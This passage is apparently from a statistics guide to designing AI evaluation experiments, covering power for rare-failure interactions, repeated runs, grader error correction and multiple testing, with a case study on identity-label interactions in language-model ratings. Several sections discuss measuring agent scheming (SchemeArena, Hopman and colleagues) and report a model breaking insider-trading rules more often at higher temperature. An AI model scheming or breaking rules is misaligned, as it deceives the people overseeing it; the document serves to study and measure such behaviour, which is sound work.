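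Finding such a failure is easier than establishing its order. The probability of seeing no failure in $n$ runs of the worst cell is $(1-q)^n$. At $q = 1\%$, it falls below 5% at 299 runs. A team that doesn't know which of the eight cells is dangerous has to run each one 299 times, for a total of 2,392 runs. With four conditions and 16 cells, the total is 4,784. Each additional condition doubles the number of runs needed to see one failure and quadruples the number needed to detect an interaction of a fixed size in log odds.

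Leaving out some cells saves runs but may miss the failure. Wright-Hughes and colleagues tested 32 of the 64 combinations of their six changes, a design known as a half fraction. If a failure occurs in only one of the 64 cells, a half fraction has an even chance of omitting that cell. If the design includes the cell, it still cannot separate each main effect from one of the five-way interactions. All the coefficients are the same size in this case, so each estimated main effect is twice the true one. Analysts who make the usual assumption that high-order interactions are negligible would then attribute the whole estimate to a single factor.

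### Cells with no failures

If a cell has no failures in $n$ runs, we can still put an upper limit on its failure rate $p$. Setting $(1-p)^n$ to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper limit of approximately $3/n$. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and warns that seeing no harm does not show that a treatment causes none. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* presents a more flexible formula for higher confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the same derivation gives an upper limit of about $4.6/n$.

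If a setting has no scheming in 100 runs, the upper limit on its scheming rate is 3%, the same as the highest baseline rate that Hopman and colleagues found. Results of 0 in 100 for one model and 3 in 100 for another would therefore be weak evidence of a difference (Fisher's exact test, P = .25).

Log odds add another difficulty because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the interaction contrast has no finite value when any of its cells has no failures. This happens often even in fairly large experiments. With three expected failures per cell, about a third of eight-cell experiments and more than half of 16-cell experiments have at least one cell with no failures. Keeping this risk below 5% takes about five expected failures per cell with eight cells and about six with 16.

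Logistic regression is usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which finds the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. When a cell has no failures, lower log odds always fit better, so there is no finite estimate, a problem called *separation*. David Firth proposed multiplying the likelihood by a penalty that shrinks towards zero as the estimated rates approach 0 or 1. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, explain that this keeps the estimates finite and reduces their bias in small samples. When comparing two groups, the penalty is equivalent to adding half a failure and half a non-failure to each group. The same is true of every cell in a factorial design if the model includes all the interactions.

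The drawback of Firth's method is that it moves estimated rates towards 50%. In an example from Puhr and colleagues, 5 of 100 people in one group and 1 of 5 in another have the event, and the method changes the estimated rates from 5% and 20% to 5.4% and 25%. The distortion can be much larger when failures are rare. In an experiment with 16 cells and eight failures, the method in effect adds half a failure and half a success to each cell. That adds eight failures in total, so the average estimated rate is almost double the observed one. Puhr and colleagues propose a correction that changes only the model's intercept, which restores the average rate without changing the estimated interactions.

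A finite estimate can still be very uncertain. Suppose a team runs each of eight cells 1,000 times and sees ten failures with all three conditions and none elsewhere. With Firth's method, the log odds are −4.55 in the worst cell and −7.60 in the others. Seven cells cancel down to one in the signed sum, so the three-way interaction is 3.05, a ratio of about 21. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{7 \times \frac{1}{0.5} + \frac{1}{10.5} + \text{non-failures}} \approx 3.76,$$

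which gives P = .42. Adding the same half counts but measuring the interaction in percentage points gives an estimate 2.7 standard errors from zero, or P = .007.

The large P value in log odds is reasonable, because the data fit a model without interaction on that scale. If each condition multiplied the odds by 100, the failure rate could be 1 in 100 million with no conditions, 1 in a million with one, 1 in 10,000 with two and 1 in 100 with all three. In 8,000 runs, the team would then expect only 0.3 failures outside the worst cell. About three out of four such experiments would have no failures there, which is also what the team would see if the failure required all three conditions.

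More runs help only slowly while the comparison cells have no failures. By the same formula, the interaction in log odds would not become significant until the worst cell had about 760 failures, which at a failure rate of 1% means about 76,000 runs in every cell. A team can therefore estimate how often the model fails under the combined conditions with far fewer runs than it needs to test whether the conditions multiply each other's effects.

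### Estimating power by simulation

The formula for $D$ assumes that the estimates follow a normal distribution and that every cell has enough failures. When some cells are likely to have no failures, a team should estimate power by simulating the experiment and its analysis.

1. Choose a failure rate for every cell. The rates should include an interaction of the size that the team wants to detect, on the scale that it will use for the analysis.
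2. Draw a random number of failures for each cell from a binomial distribution with that rate and the planned number of runs. If the plan includes repeats of the same scenarios, draw a rate for each scenario first, because those runs are not independent.
3. Analyze the simulated data exactly as planned for the real data, including the method for empty cells and any correction for multiple tests.
4. Record the P value, the estimate and whether any cell was empty.
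5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The share of significant results is the power.
6. Set the interaction to zero, keep the other effects, and repeat the whole procedure. The share of significant results is now the false positive rate.
7. Change the number of runs until the power reaches 80%, then try other plausible failure rates.

The number of simulated experiments determines how precise the power estimate is. If the true power is 80%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 simulated experiments and 0.4 points with 10,000. MRC CBU's example code uses 20 batches of 100 simulated studies, which is enough to compare main effects with interactions.

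Step 6 matters because a test can be far too cautious when failures are scarce. In an experiment with eight cells, one expected failure in each and no true effects, Firth's estimates of the three-way interaction have a standard deviation of 2.0, calculated from the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and more failures. The standard error calculated from the same counts is typically about 2.9. A nominal 5% test therefore gives a significant result in far fewer than 5% of such experiments, and its power to detect a real but modest interaction is lower than the usual formula gives.

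Puhr and colleagues recommend confidence intervals based on the penalized likelihood instead of the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. A team planning a scheming experiment still needs to run its own simulations. Puhr and colleagues simulated 500 to 3,000 observations, with event rates from 1% to 10% and more than 20 expected events, and their models had ten variables but no interactions. A scheming experiment may have fewer failures, divided among more cells.

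The assumed failure rates in the comparison cells need the most attention because they contribute most of the variance, and pilot runs are likely to show no failures there. If a pilot has no failures in 300 runs of a cell, the rate could be anywhere from zero to 1%, so the team should simulate several values in this range. If the power is adequate only near 1%, the experiment can still estimate how often the worst combination fails, but it can't reliably determine the order of the interaction.

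### Raising the failure rate

Another way to get more failures is to choose conditions in which they are common. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) built the 400 scenarios in *SchemeArena* this way. Each has a harmless task that an agent can complete without scheming. Language models generated candidate scenarios with files, tools and a long-term goal for the agent. Four models then attempted them, given the goal and a light hint to pursue it. One of the four, Qwen3-32B, also judged all the runs, and the researchers kept a scenario only if this judge labeled at least one model's run as scheming.

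Ruan and colleagues then varied four factors: the long-term goal, pressure to succeed, the level of detail in the hints and the type of oversight. With all four turned off, the scheming rate ranged from 21.7% to 31.9% across models, far above the near-zero baseline of Hopman and colleagues. Selection may explain only part of this gap, since the two studies also used different models and tasks.

At a failure rate of 25%, detecting a twofold three-way interaction takes about 5,600 runs, compared with 34,900 at 3% and more than a million at 1 in 1,000. The calculation for 25% includes non-failures, which can be ignored only when they far outnumber failures. Detecting a twofold two-way interaction at 25% takes about 1,400 runs. Running each of the 400 scenarios once in each cell of a 2×2 design would give 1,600 runs, which would be enough if all runs were independent.

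The design still limits which interactions a team can estimate. The four factors have two, two, three and three levels, which makes 36 combinations, but the study used only seven main setups. Four of these cover every combination of long-term goal and pressure, so a team can test whether those two factors interact. The other three add hints and oversight, but three setups are too few to cross those factors with the first two. The data therefore can't identify a three-way interaction, however many scenarios fail.

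Selection also changes the population that the results describe. If each of the four models attempts a scenario once and has a 50% chance of scheming, the scenario has a 94% chance of being in the final set. If each model has a 1% chance of scheming, the scenario's chance falls to 4%. A set chosen this way will contain few scenarios with rare failures, even if such scenarios make up most of the situations that agents encounter. Ruan and colleagues caution that their rates are not estimates of how often agents scheme in real use.

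The interactions may also change, because all the selection runs included a goal and a hint. Suppose an agent schemes in some scenario only when it is under pressure and has no hint. The selection runs would probably miss this, and the scenario would be dropped before the experiment began. Scenarios where goals and hints strongly affect scheming are more likely to remain. The selected set could therefore make those two factors seem more important than they are, and combinations without them less important.

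Adding a condition that encourages failure, such as the adversarial instructions of Hopman and colleagues, has a similar drawback. The experiment then estimates the three-way interaction only with that condition present. Applying the result to ordinary instructions assumes that the condition doesn't change the interaction, which means the four-way interaction is zero. A team testing whether failures are low-order would be assuming part of the answer. It could check by running the most dangerous cell under ordinary instructions. If 299 runs produce no failure, the rate there is probably below 1%, though the interaction could still exist at a lower rate. The team could also use estimates from the model's output probabilities, which don't require any run to fail.

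Grading errors can also raise the measured rate. Ruan and colleagues compared their judge with human labels and report 83.0% accuracy, 83.0% precision (the share of flagged runs that humans also labeled as scheming) and 100% recall (the share of scheming runs that the judge flagged). These figures are possible together only if the judge flagged every run in the comparison, so they provide no evidence that it can recognize a run without scheming. When failures are rare, even a good judge can hide an interaction. If the true failure rates are 0.1% in one cell and 1% in another, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, the measured rates will be about 1.1% and 2.0%. The tenfold difference then looks less than twofold, and more runs with the same judge will not correct this.

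## How many repeated runs each cell needs

The run totals for the scheming experiment are calculated as if every run were independent. In practice, a team has a limited number of scenarios and runs each one several times, and runs of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome. The team therefore has to divide its budget between new scenarios and repeats.

The maintainers of Inspect Evals, a public repository of more than 70 tests of language models, choose the number of repeats by measuring variance (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*). They pick 100 samples (Inspect's term for questions or scenarios) at random and run the model ten times on each. They calculate how much the runs of a single sample vary and how much the 100 sample averages vary, then choose enough repeats that the within-sample variance, divided by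 the number of repeats, is much smaller than the variance of the averages. Further repeats hardly improve the result.

The rule comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population. With $n$ questions and $K$ responses to each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{E[\sigma^2]}{K}\right),$$

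where $\text{Var}(x)$ is the variance of the questions' true average scores and $E[\sigma^2]$ is the average variance among responses to the same question. More responses shrink only the part that contains $K$.

In Miller's example, two models answer the same 198 questions. Raising the number of responses per question from 1 to 10 cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. These figures are based on assumed variances. By the same formula, unlimited responses per question would lower the minimum only to 6.6%. Asking 1,980 different questions once each would lower it to 4.2%, using the same number of runs as asking 198 questions ten times each.

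Miller's $\text{Var}(x)$ is the variance of the samples' true averages, but the Inspect procedure uses observed averages of ten runs, which differ by chance even if all samples have the same failure rate. This adds a tenth of the within-sample variance to the variance of the averages. The within-sample variance is therefore rarely much more than ten times the variance of the averages, and the rule can lead users to conclude that repeats have stopped helping when they would help indefinitely. Subtracting a tenth of the within-sample variance from the variance of the averages corrects this.

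### How much a repeat is worth

Suppose a cell contains $J$ scenarios and each one runs $R$ times. Scenario $j$ fails with probability $p_j$. Across scenarios, these probabilities have mean $p$ and variance $\tau^2$. The observed rate in scenario $j$ varies around $p_j$ with variance $p_j(1-p_j)/R$, and $p_j$ itself varies around $p$ with variance $\tau^2$. Averaging over $J$ independent scenarios divides both by $J$, so the cell's observed failure rate has variance

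$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\tau^2}{J} + \frac{E[p_j(1-p_j)]}{JR}.$$

A single run of a randomly chosen scenario has variance $p(1-p)$, which is the sum of $\tau^2$ and the average within-scenario variance. Let $\rho = \tau^2/(p(1-p))$ be the share that comes from differences between scenarios. It is also the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. Substituting it gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{JR}\,\bigl[1+(R-1)\rho\bigr].$$

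The fraction is the variance that $JR$ independent runs would have, and the bracket is the design effect, which was about 4 in the clustered analysis of the cancer study. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs. The table shows this number for three ways of allocating 1,000 runs.

| Design | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
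| 1,000 scenarios × 1 run | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 scenarios × 10 runs | 1,000 | 917 | 526 | 100 |
| 10 scenarios × 100 runs | 1,000 | 503 | 92 | 10 |

At ρ = 0.1, ten scenarios with 100 repeats each are worth about 92 independent runs. Unlimited repeats would raise this only to $J/\rho$, or 100.

### Two ways to fail 1% of the time

A failure rate of 1% can mean that every scenario fails in 1% of its runs (ρ = 0) or that 1% of scenarios fail every time (ρ = 1). A team that runs 1,000 scenarios once each will see about ten failures in either case, so it can't tell which is true.

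With ten scenarios and 100 repeats of each, the team will again see about ten failures if every scenario fails 1% of the time. If instead 1% of scenarios always fail, there is a 90% chance that the ten include none of them and the team sees no failures in 1,000 runs. Otherwise it will usually see 100 failures, all in one scenario, and estimate a failure rate of 10%.

At a 1% failure rate, ρ = 0.1 is much closer to the second case than you might expect from its value. It would arise if about one scenario in eleven failed in 11% of its runs and the rest never failed. Ten randomly chosen scenarios would then have a 38% chance of including none that can fail.

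After one failure, the probability that a repeat of the same scenario also fails is $p + (1-p)\rho$. With $p$ = 1%, this is 1% at ρ = 0 and about 11% at ρ = 0.1. A team can therefore estimate ρ by rerunning scenarios that failed in a single run. In a pilot of 100 samples with ten runs each, pairs of failures within one sample provide the same information. At a 1% failure rate, the pilot would produce an average of 0.45 such pairs if ρ = 0 and 4.9 if ρ = 0.1. At a rate of 0.1%, it would produce only one failure on average and provide almost no information about ρ.

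Published results give some idea of how large ρ gets for more common outcomes. Miller reports standard errors for a test of 250 mathematics questions, each given in ten languages. Allowing for the similarity between translations raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points, which implies a ρ of about 0.28.

Results can vary just as much between different wordings of an agent's task. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave nine models three dilemmas, each with five paraphrases and five levels of stakes, and ran each of the 25 combinations per dilemma 100 times. To measure the differences between paraphrases, they subtracted the variance expected from chance alone, a step the Inspect procedure omits. For eight of the nine models, changing only the wording moved the rate of a given action by more than 50 percentage points in at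 least one dilemma, and the largest shift was 99 points.

In one dilemma, an agent for a financial service must decide whether to directly answer a question about data policies. ρ for Llama 3.3, calculated from the published scores, was about 0.24, so the 500 runs at each level of stakes provide about as much information as 20 independent runs for predicting its response to a new paraphrase. Libert and colleagues use 500 as the effective sample size when they test for trends across levels. That number is reasonable for conclusions about the five paraphrases they tested but far too high for conclusions about paraphrases in general.

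Lowering the temperature to make repeats agree doesn't solve the problem. Miller warns that it can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which repeats can't reduce. Lowering the temperature also changes the behavior under study. When Libert and colleagues repeated an insider-trading test at different temperatures, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature zero and 53.3% at 0.6.

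### When more repeats are worth buying

If new scenarios cost nothing to prepare, running each one once gives the most precise failure rate for a given number of runs. Good agent scenarios are expensive, however, because someone has to build the files and tools and check that the task works. Suppose that preparing a scenario costs $C$ times as much as one run. Minimizing the variance for a fixed budget gives

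$$R = \sqrt{C \cdot \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

If a scenario uses as much of the budget as 100 runs, the best number of repeats is 30 at ρ = 0.1 and about 100 at ρ = 0.01. If it uses only as much as one run, the best numbers fall to 3 and 10.

Repeats are also worthwhile when the conclusion concerns only the scenarios tested, such as the ten tasks that a company's agent performs. The variance between scenarios then doesn't matter, so 100 repeats of each task give the full benefit of 1,000 runs. To estimate ρ, a team needs to run some scenarios at least twice, whatever the repeats cost.

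No fixed number of repeats suits every experiment. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Žatuchin (2026) studied how many times to ask chatbots the same question about brands. Žatuchin measured reliability, the share of the variance in question averages that reflects real differences between questions. With five runs per question, reliability was 0.96 for 250 different questions but 0.27 for five versions of one question. Žatuchin withdrew the fixed numbers of runs recommended in the paper's first version because they were based on results from synthetic data. Žatuchin now recommends running a pilot and setting the number of repeats to four times the ratio of within-question to between-question variance.

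At ρ = 0.1, this rule gives 36 repeats, which provide 80% of the precision (one over the variance) that unlimited repeats would. But the rule is meant for telling scenarios apart, and it doesn't account for the cost of a new one. Low reliability is not a problem for a team estimating a cell's failure rate, because if scenarios hardly differ, a repeat provides almost as much information as a new scenario.

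### The same scenarios in every cell

An interaction contrast compares cells, so the allocation also depends on whether the cells share scenarios. Suppose one server job is unusually easy to get wrong and adds two percentage points to the failure rate of any of the eight cells that includes it. The contrast has four plus signs and four minus signs, so the two points cancel if the job appears in every cell. If it appears in only one cell, the estimated interaction shifts by two points. The effect also cancels in log odds if the job multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor in every cell.

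Miller recommends the two-cell version of this for comparing models, which is to take the difference on each question and then average the differences. For an interaction, a team can calculate the whole contrast within each scenario and average the results. Let $\tau_d^2$ be the variance of the true contrasts across scenarios and $\sigma^2$ the average within-scenario variance of a run. With three two-level factors, the average contrast has variance

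$$\frac{\tau_d^2}{J} + \frac{8\sigma^2}{JR}.$$

The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, of a three-way contrast for 1,000 runs per cell, a 1% failure rate in every cell and ρ = 0.1.

| Scenarios | 100 per cell × 10 repeats | 10 per cell × 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Different in each cell | 1.23 | 2.94 |
| Same in every cell, equal contrasts | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Same in every cell, contrasts vary (SD 5 points) | 0.98 | 1.79 |

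If scenarios differ only in their general difficulty, using the same ones in every cell makes ten scenarios as good as 100. But if they respond differently to the factors, $\tau_d^2$ remains, and only adding scenarios will reduce its contribution. The cancer study had this problem with models instead of scenarios.

If adding a scenario takes as many resources as $C = 100$ runs, the best number of repeats per cell for the last row is $\sqrt{C\sigma^2/\tau_d^2}$, or about 19. A pilot can estimate the two variances, but only roughly when failures are rare.

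Using the same scenarios in every cell helps least with the failures that are hardest to find. If an agent fails only when all three conditions hold, and only in some scenarios, each scenario's contrast is its failure rate in the cell that combines all three, so there is no general difficulty for the shared scenarios to cancel. When one scenario in eleven is vulnerable, an experiment with ten shared scenarios has a 38% chance of including no vulnerable ones, and repeating those ten will then never reveal the three-way interaction.

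The analysis should treat the scenario as the unit. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the $J$ scenario contrasts divided by $\sqrt{J}$, which accounts for differences in how scenarios respond to the factors. Inspect similarly averages the repeats of each sample before it calculates statistics over samples, according to Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*. With rare failures and few scenarios, most contrasts will be exactly zero, and the formula can seriously understate the uncertainty. The simulation described for the scheming experiment is a safer guide if it draws a separate response to the factors for each scenario.

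### Grader errors that repeats cannot remove

Everything so far assumes that the recorded failures are real. With the earlier grader, which catches every failure but also flags 1% of harmless runs, about ten in eleven recorded failures are false when the true failure rate is 0.1%. Repeated runs don't remove these errors, and the Inspect Evals guide warns that standard error bars don't show them either, because the bars measure only sampling noise.

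Let $s$ be the grader's sensitivity (the probability that it flags a real failure) and $f$ its false-positive rate. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the recorded rate is

$$p = s\theta + f(1-\theta) = f + (s-f)\theta.$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same in every cell, the effect of grading errors on an interaction depends on the scale. In percentage points, the additive $f$ term cancels, and the interaction is only multiplied by $s-f$, which is 0.99 here. In log odds, $f$ does not cancel. When this grader scores the server example, the three-way interaction falls from 0.92 to 0.36 in log odds, which is a drop in the ratio from 2.5 to 1.4.

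The standard error also falls, from 2.09 to 0.80 with 1,000 runs per cell, because the cells now contain about 80 false failures in addition to the 24 real ones. A team that ignores grader error will therefore see a smaller interaction with a narrower confidence interval. With enough runs, the team could wrongly conclude that the interaction is negligible.

Grading errors can also create a false interaction if the false-positive rate differs between cells. A grader may be more likely to flag transcripts with conflicting instructions and a tight deadline, even when the agent did nothing wrong. If the grader flags 2% of harmless runs in the worst cell and 1% in each of the others, an agent that never fails will appear to have a three-way interaction with a ratio of about 2.

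### Correcting the rates with human labels

If people label a subsample of runs, the team can estimate $s$ and $f$ and solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - \hat f}{\hat s - \hat f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends for language model judges. In the worst cell of the server example, the recorded rate of 1.99% becomes (1.99 − 1)/0.99 = 1.0%. In the safest cells, 1.099% becomes 0.1%. Using the corrected rates in the contrast restores the interaction of 0.92.

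The subsample has to cover every cell. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) added up to 1.18 for one model and 1.53 for the other, where guessing would give 1. With differences like this, applying the same correction to both models can reverse a comparison, and one shared correction in the study gave a confidently negative estimate of a difference that was really positive. Sharing a correction across cells carries the same risk if the cells affect the grader differently.

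For rare failures, the correction needs a very precise estimate of $f$. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, which in the notation used here is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \theta^2\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of graded runs, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and failed runs with human labels. When $\theta$ is small, the term with $m_0$ matters far more than the one with $m_1$. The Inspect Evals guide suggests starting with 50 to 100 human labels and collecting more if the intervals are too wide. With 1,000 graded runs and 100 labeled harmless ones, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 1.1 percentage points, more than ten times the true rate of 0.1%. Reducing the uncertainty in $f$ alone to 0.1 points would take about 9,900 labels.

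Having people check every run that the grader flags costs much less. In the server experiment, they would check about 104 of the 8,000 runs. Removing the false positives leaves the 24 real failures and returns the standard error to 2.09. The experiment then estimates the right quantity, but it still has only 7% power to detect the interaction.

This check doesn't find failures that the grader missed. If the grader misses the same share in every cell, the recorded rates all fall by the same factor. When failures are rare, that factor almost cancels from a contrast in log odds. If the grader misses a larger share in the worst cell, the interaction will look too small. Checking a random sample of unflagged runs is inefficient, because 3,000 labels with no failures would only show that the rate of missed failures is probably below 0.1%. A team can instead give the grader known failures that resemble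 those expected in each cell. If it catches 100 out of 100, its sensitivity to failures of that kind is probably at least 97%.

The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* (2025) proposes estimating grader effects in the same statistical model used for the main research question, with a coefficient for the difference between human and automated graders. In a factorial experiment, the model would have to let that difference vary between cells. Otherwise it would assume that the grader makes the same errors in every cell, and any extra errors in the worst cell would again look like an interaction.

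## A search for interactions among 738 pairs of identity labels

The tests so far concerned one interaction named in advance. A team that doesn't know which conditions combine has to search, and a search through hundreds of candidates will find some that look significant by chance. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) searched for interactions in how language models judge people. They generated 10,000 fictional Indian personas, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic class, religion and caste. Thirteen open models with up to 24 billion parameters, along with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rated every persona on 82 questionnaire items, such as "This person is the life of the party".

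The six attributes are factors and their labels are levels. The team looked for pairs of labels, such as transgender person and senior citizen, that shift the ratings by more or less than the sum of the two labels' separate effects. Of the 971 possible pairs, the team excluded those that combined a caste with a religion, because each persona's religion depended on its caste, and 47 pairs with fewer than 50 personas each, which left 738.

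The outcome is a rating rather than a rare failure, so every answer is informative. The study measures interactions in standard deviations of the ratings after accounting for the main effects. For a failure that occurs 1% of the time, one standard deviation is about 10 percentage points, so an interaction of that size would raise the rate to 11%. The detection rates below are therefore optimistic for rare failures. The models also answered at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness between repeats.

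### Removing interactions but keeping main effects

Two labels together can move a model's ratings farther from a reference than either label does alone, even when the labels don't interact. Many audits of bias report an interaction whenever this happens, and Rahul and colleagues show why that is wrong. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the effects add up, Muslim women are $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$ points from the reference, farther than either group. An audit using the same rule would report an interaction in the server example when instructions are consistent, because a deadline and broad permissions together give a failure rate of 0.4% and either alone gives 0.2%.

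Their own test compares each pair with the sum of its separate effects:

1. Fit a linear regression with a coefficient for every label and no interactions. This gives a predicted set of ratings $\hat y_i$ for each persona $i$.
2. For each pair of labels $a$ and $b$, average the differences between the actual ratings $y_i$ and the predictions over the $n_{ab}$ personas with both labels. The length of this average is the pair's distance from the additive prediction:

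$$\delta(a,b) = \left\| \frac{1}{n_{ab}} \sum_{i \in (a,b)} (y_i - \hat y_i) \right\|.$$

3. Create 2,000 datasets without interactions. Each keeps the predictions but flips the signs of the differences (the *residuals*) at random, one flip per persona. An interaction pushes the residuals of a pair's personas in the same direction, so random flips cancel it. The main effects stay, because they are part of the predictions. Refit the model and recalculate every distance in each dataset.
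4. Standardize each distance by the mean and standard deviation of that pair's distances, because small groups of personas vary more.
5. Record the largest standardized distance in each artificial dataset. A pair is significant if its actual standardized distance exceeds 95% of these maxima.

Flipping signs works if the residuals are symmetric around zero. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) lists this among its conditions. Rare failures violate this symmetry. At a predicted rate of 1%, the residual is −0.01 when the agent behaves well and +0.99 when it fails. In a cell with no failures, every residual is tiny, and flipping signs produces artificial data with far too little variation. A team studying rare failures could instead fit a logistic regression without the interactions being tested and draw new failures at random from its predicted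 rates. The comparison with the maxima then works as before.

### Planting interactions to check the method

Nobody knows which detections in real answers are correct, so Rahul and colleagues built synthetic datasets from the answers of three models. They kept the main effects and the noise but removed all interactions. In some datasets, they then planted new interactions by shifting the ratings of chosen pairs by a known amount. In datasets with no planted interactions, every detection was false. The table shows the results on continuous ratings, with planted interactions of one standard deviation.

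| Measure | Artificial data for comparison | Datasets with a false detection | False detections per dataset | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual criterion | Labels shuffled | 100% | 66.1 | 48% |
| Usual criterion | Signs flipped | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32% |
| Distance from additive prediction | Signs flipped | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84% |

Shuffling gives each persona the labels of another one. This removes the main effects along with the interactions, so a pair of labels with two strong main effects can look exceptional even without an interaction. Flipping signs corrects these false detections but doesn't recover missed interactions. The usual criterion measures distance from the average persona, and that distance barely changes when an interaction affects traits that the separate labels don't.

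The 84% comes from a favorable test because, as Rahul and colleagues acknowledge, the planted interactions copied a pattern that the method had already detected in real answers. With five randomly chosen pairs and ratings combined into nine trait scores, the method found 95% of interactions of one standard deviation, 52% of those half as large and 2% of those a fifth as large. When a planted interaction affected a single questionnaire item, the method found 53%, while a separate regression for each item found 97%.

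The error rate of 8.7% is above the intended 5%, but its confidence interval runs from 4.7% to 24.4%. A more precise check, with 500 datasets in each of 22 settings, gave rates from 2.6% to 7.0%.

### Rounding creates interactions

Questionnaire answers are whole numbers, so two labels can interact in the recorded answers even when their effects on the underlying score are additive. Suppose a persona's underlying score is 2.2, the answer changes from 2 to 3 at 2.5, and each label adds 0.2. Either label alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. This is another case of the mechanical interactions that Simonsohn described.

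In synthetic data with rounded answers, every method made more errors. The planted interactions here were two standard deviations in size.

| Method | Datasets with a false detection | Planted interactions found | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from additive prediction | 20% | 78% | 72% |
| Regression per item, robust standard errors | 99% | 59% | 20% |
| Regression per item, classical standard errors | 100% | 86% | 20% |
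| MAIHDA | 97% | 76% | 28% |
| PERMANOVA | 73% | 73% | 2% |

MAIHDA is a multilevel model from social epidemiology that adds a random effect for each subgroup to the additive prediction. PERMANOVA tests all the pairs from two attributes together and can't identify which one interacts, which explains the 2%. Both ran on only 30 datasets, all with rounded ratings, so the comparison doesn't show how they would perform on continuous ratings.

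The 20% rate excludes detections in about three pairs per dataset where rounding alone had created a detectable interaction. Including them raises the rate to 40%, the figure that Rahul and colleagues report a literal reading of their preregistered plan requires. When they made the average answers exactly additive but kept the rounded noise, the rate returned to 4.7%. The extra detections therefore reflected real interactions on the answer scale.

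A pass/fail outcome is the coarsest possible rounding because it has only two values. If a search for failures adds up percentage points, it will find many interactions of this kind, and a larger sample will only reveal more of them.

### What the search found and missed

In the trait scores of real answers, the test detected interactions for an average of 22 of the 738 pairs (3.0%) in each open model. The usual criterion with shuffled labels detected 52, about nine of which the test also detected. The largest group in every model combined gender identity with sexual orientation. Rewording the prompts often changed the direction of these interactions.

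In five models, the researchers repeated the search with 5,000 new personas, and about half of the original detections were significant again. The others could still be real, because the new sample was half the size and a real interaction that had barely passed the threshold would probably not pass it again.

Rahul and colleagues also planted pure three-way effects. The test detected them only in the three pairs that the labels form, and only when the effects were as large as one standard deviation on trait scores or two on single items. If an effect occurs only in personas with all three labels, the average for any two of those labels moves by a fraction of the effect, about a fifth when the third factor is age, because age has five levels. A search through pairs can therefore miss a three-way interaction or report it as a two-way one.

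A direct search for three-way interactions would need far more personas. By calculation from the published lists, the labels form 4,745 triples, excluding those that combine caste and religion. A caste label appears in 3,689 of these, and even the most common kind would average only 27 personas, well below the minimum of 50.

The search also missed a two-way interaction. It detected the pair Dalit (a caste label) and poor working class in two of the 13 open models on single items and in none on trait scores. The researchers then tested caste and class directly by giving each model four versions of the same persona, Brahmin or Dalit and rich or poor working class, with everything else unchanged. They calculated the interaction within each persona. In 12 of the 13 models, this interaction was larger than a reference interaction between neighboring levels of age and class, where they expected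 little effect.

The direct test had two advantages over the search. It used the same persona in all four cells, which cancels the effects of the persona's other characteristics, just as using the same scenarios in each cell cancels the effects of the scenarios. It also tested only one planned contrast, so it didn't have to meet a threshold set for 738 pairs.

### Four ways to correct for many tests

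Sixty tests at the 5% level would produce three false detections on average if there were no real effects, as *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) points out. The following methods limit such errors for $m$ tests at an overall level of 5%.

| Method | Rule | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Detect every effect with $P \le 0.05/m$ | At most a 5% chance of any false detection |
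| Holm | Compare the smallest P value with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on; stop at the first that fails | Same as Bonferroni |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Sort the P values, find the largest $j$ for which the $j$th is at most $0.05j/m$, and detect the first $j$ | On average, at most 5% of detections are false |
| Maximum statistic | Use the value that the largest of all test statistics exceeds in 5% of datasets without effects | At most a 5% chance of any false detection, if the artificial data are realistic |

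Bonferroni's correction limits the chance of at least one false positive however the tests are related, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. Holm's method has the same guarantee and never detects fewer effects than Bonferroni's. Its advantage is tiny when few effects are real. After ten detections among 385 tests, for example, the threshold rises only from 0.05/385 to 0.05/375. In Rahul and colleagues' benchmark, the two methods produced almost identical results.

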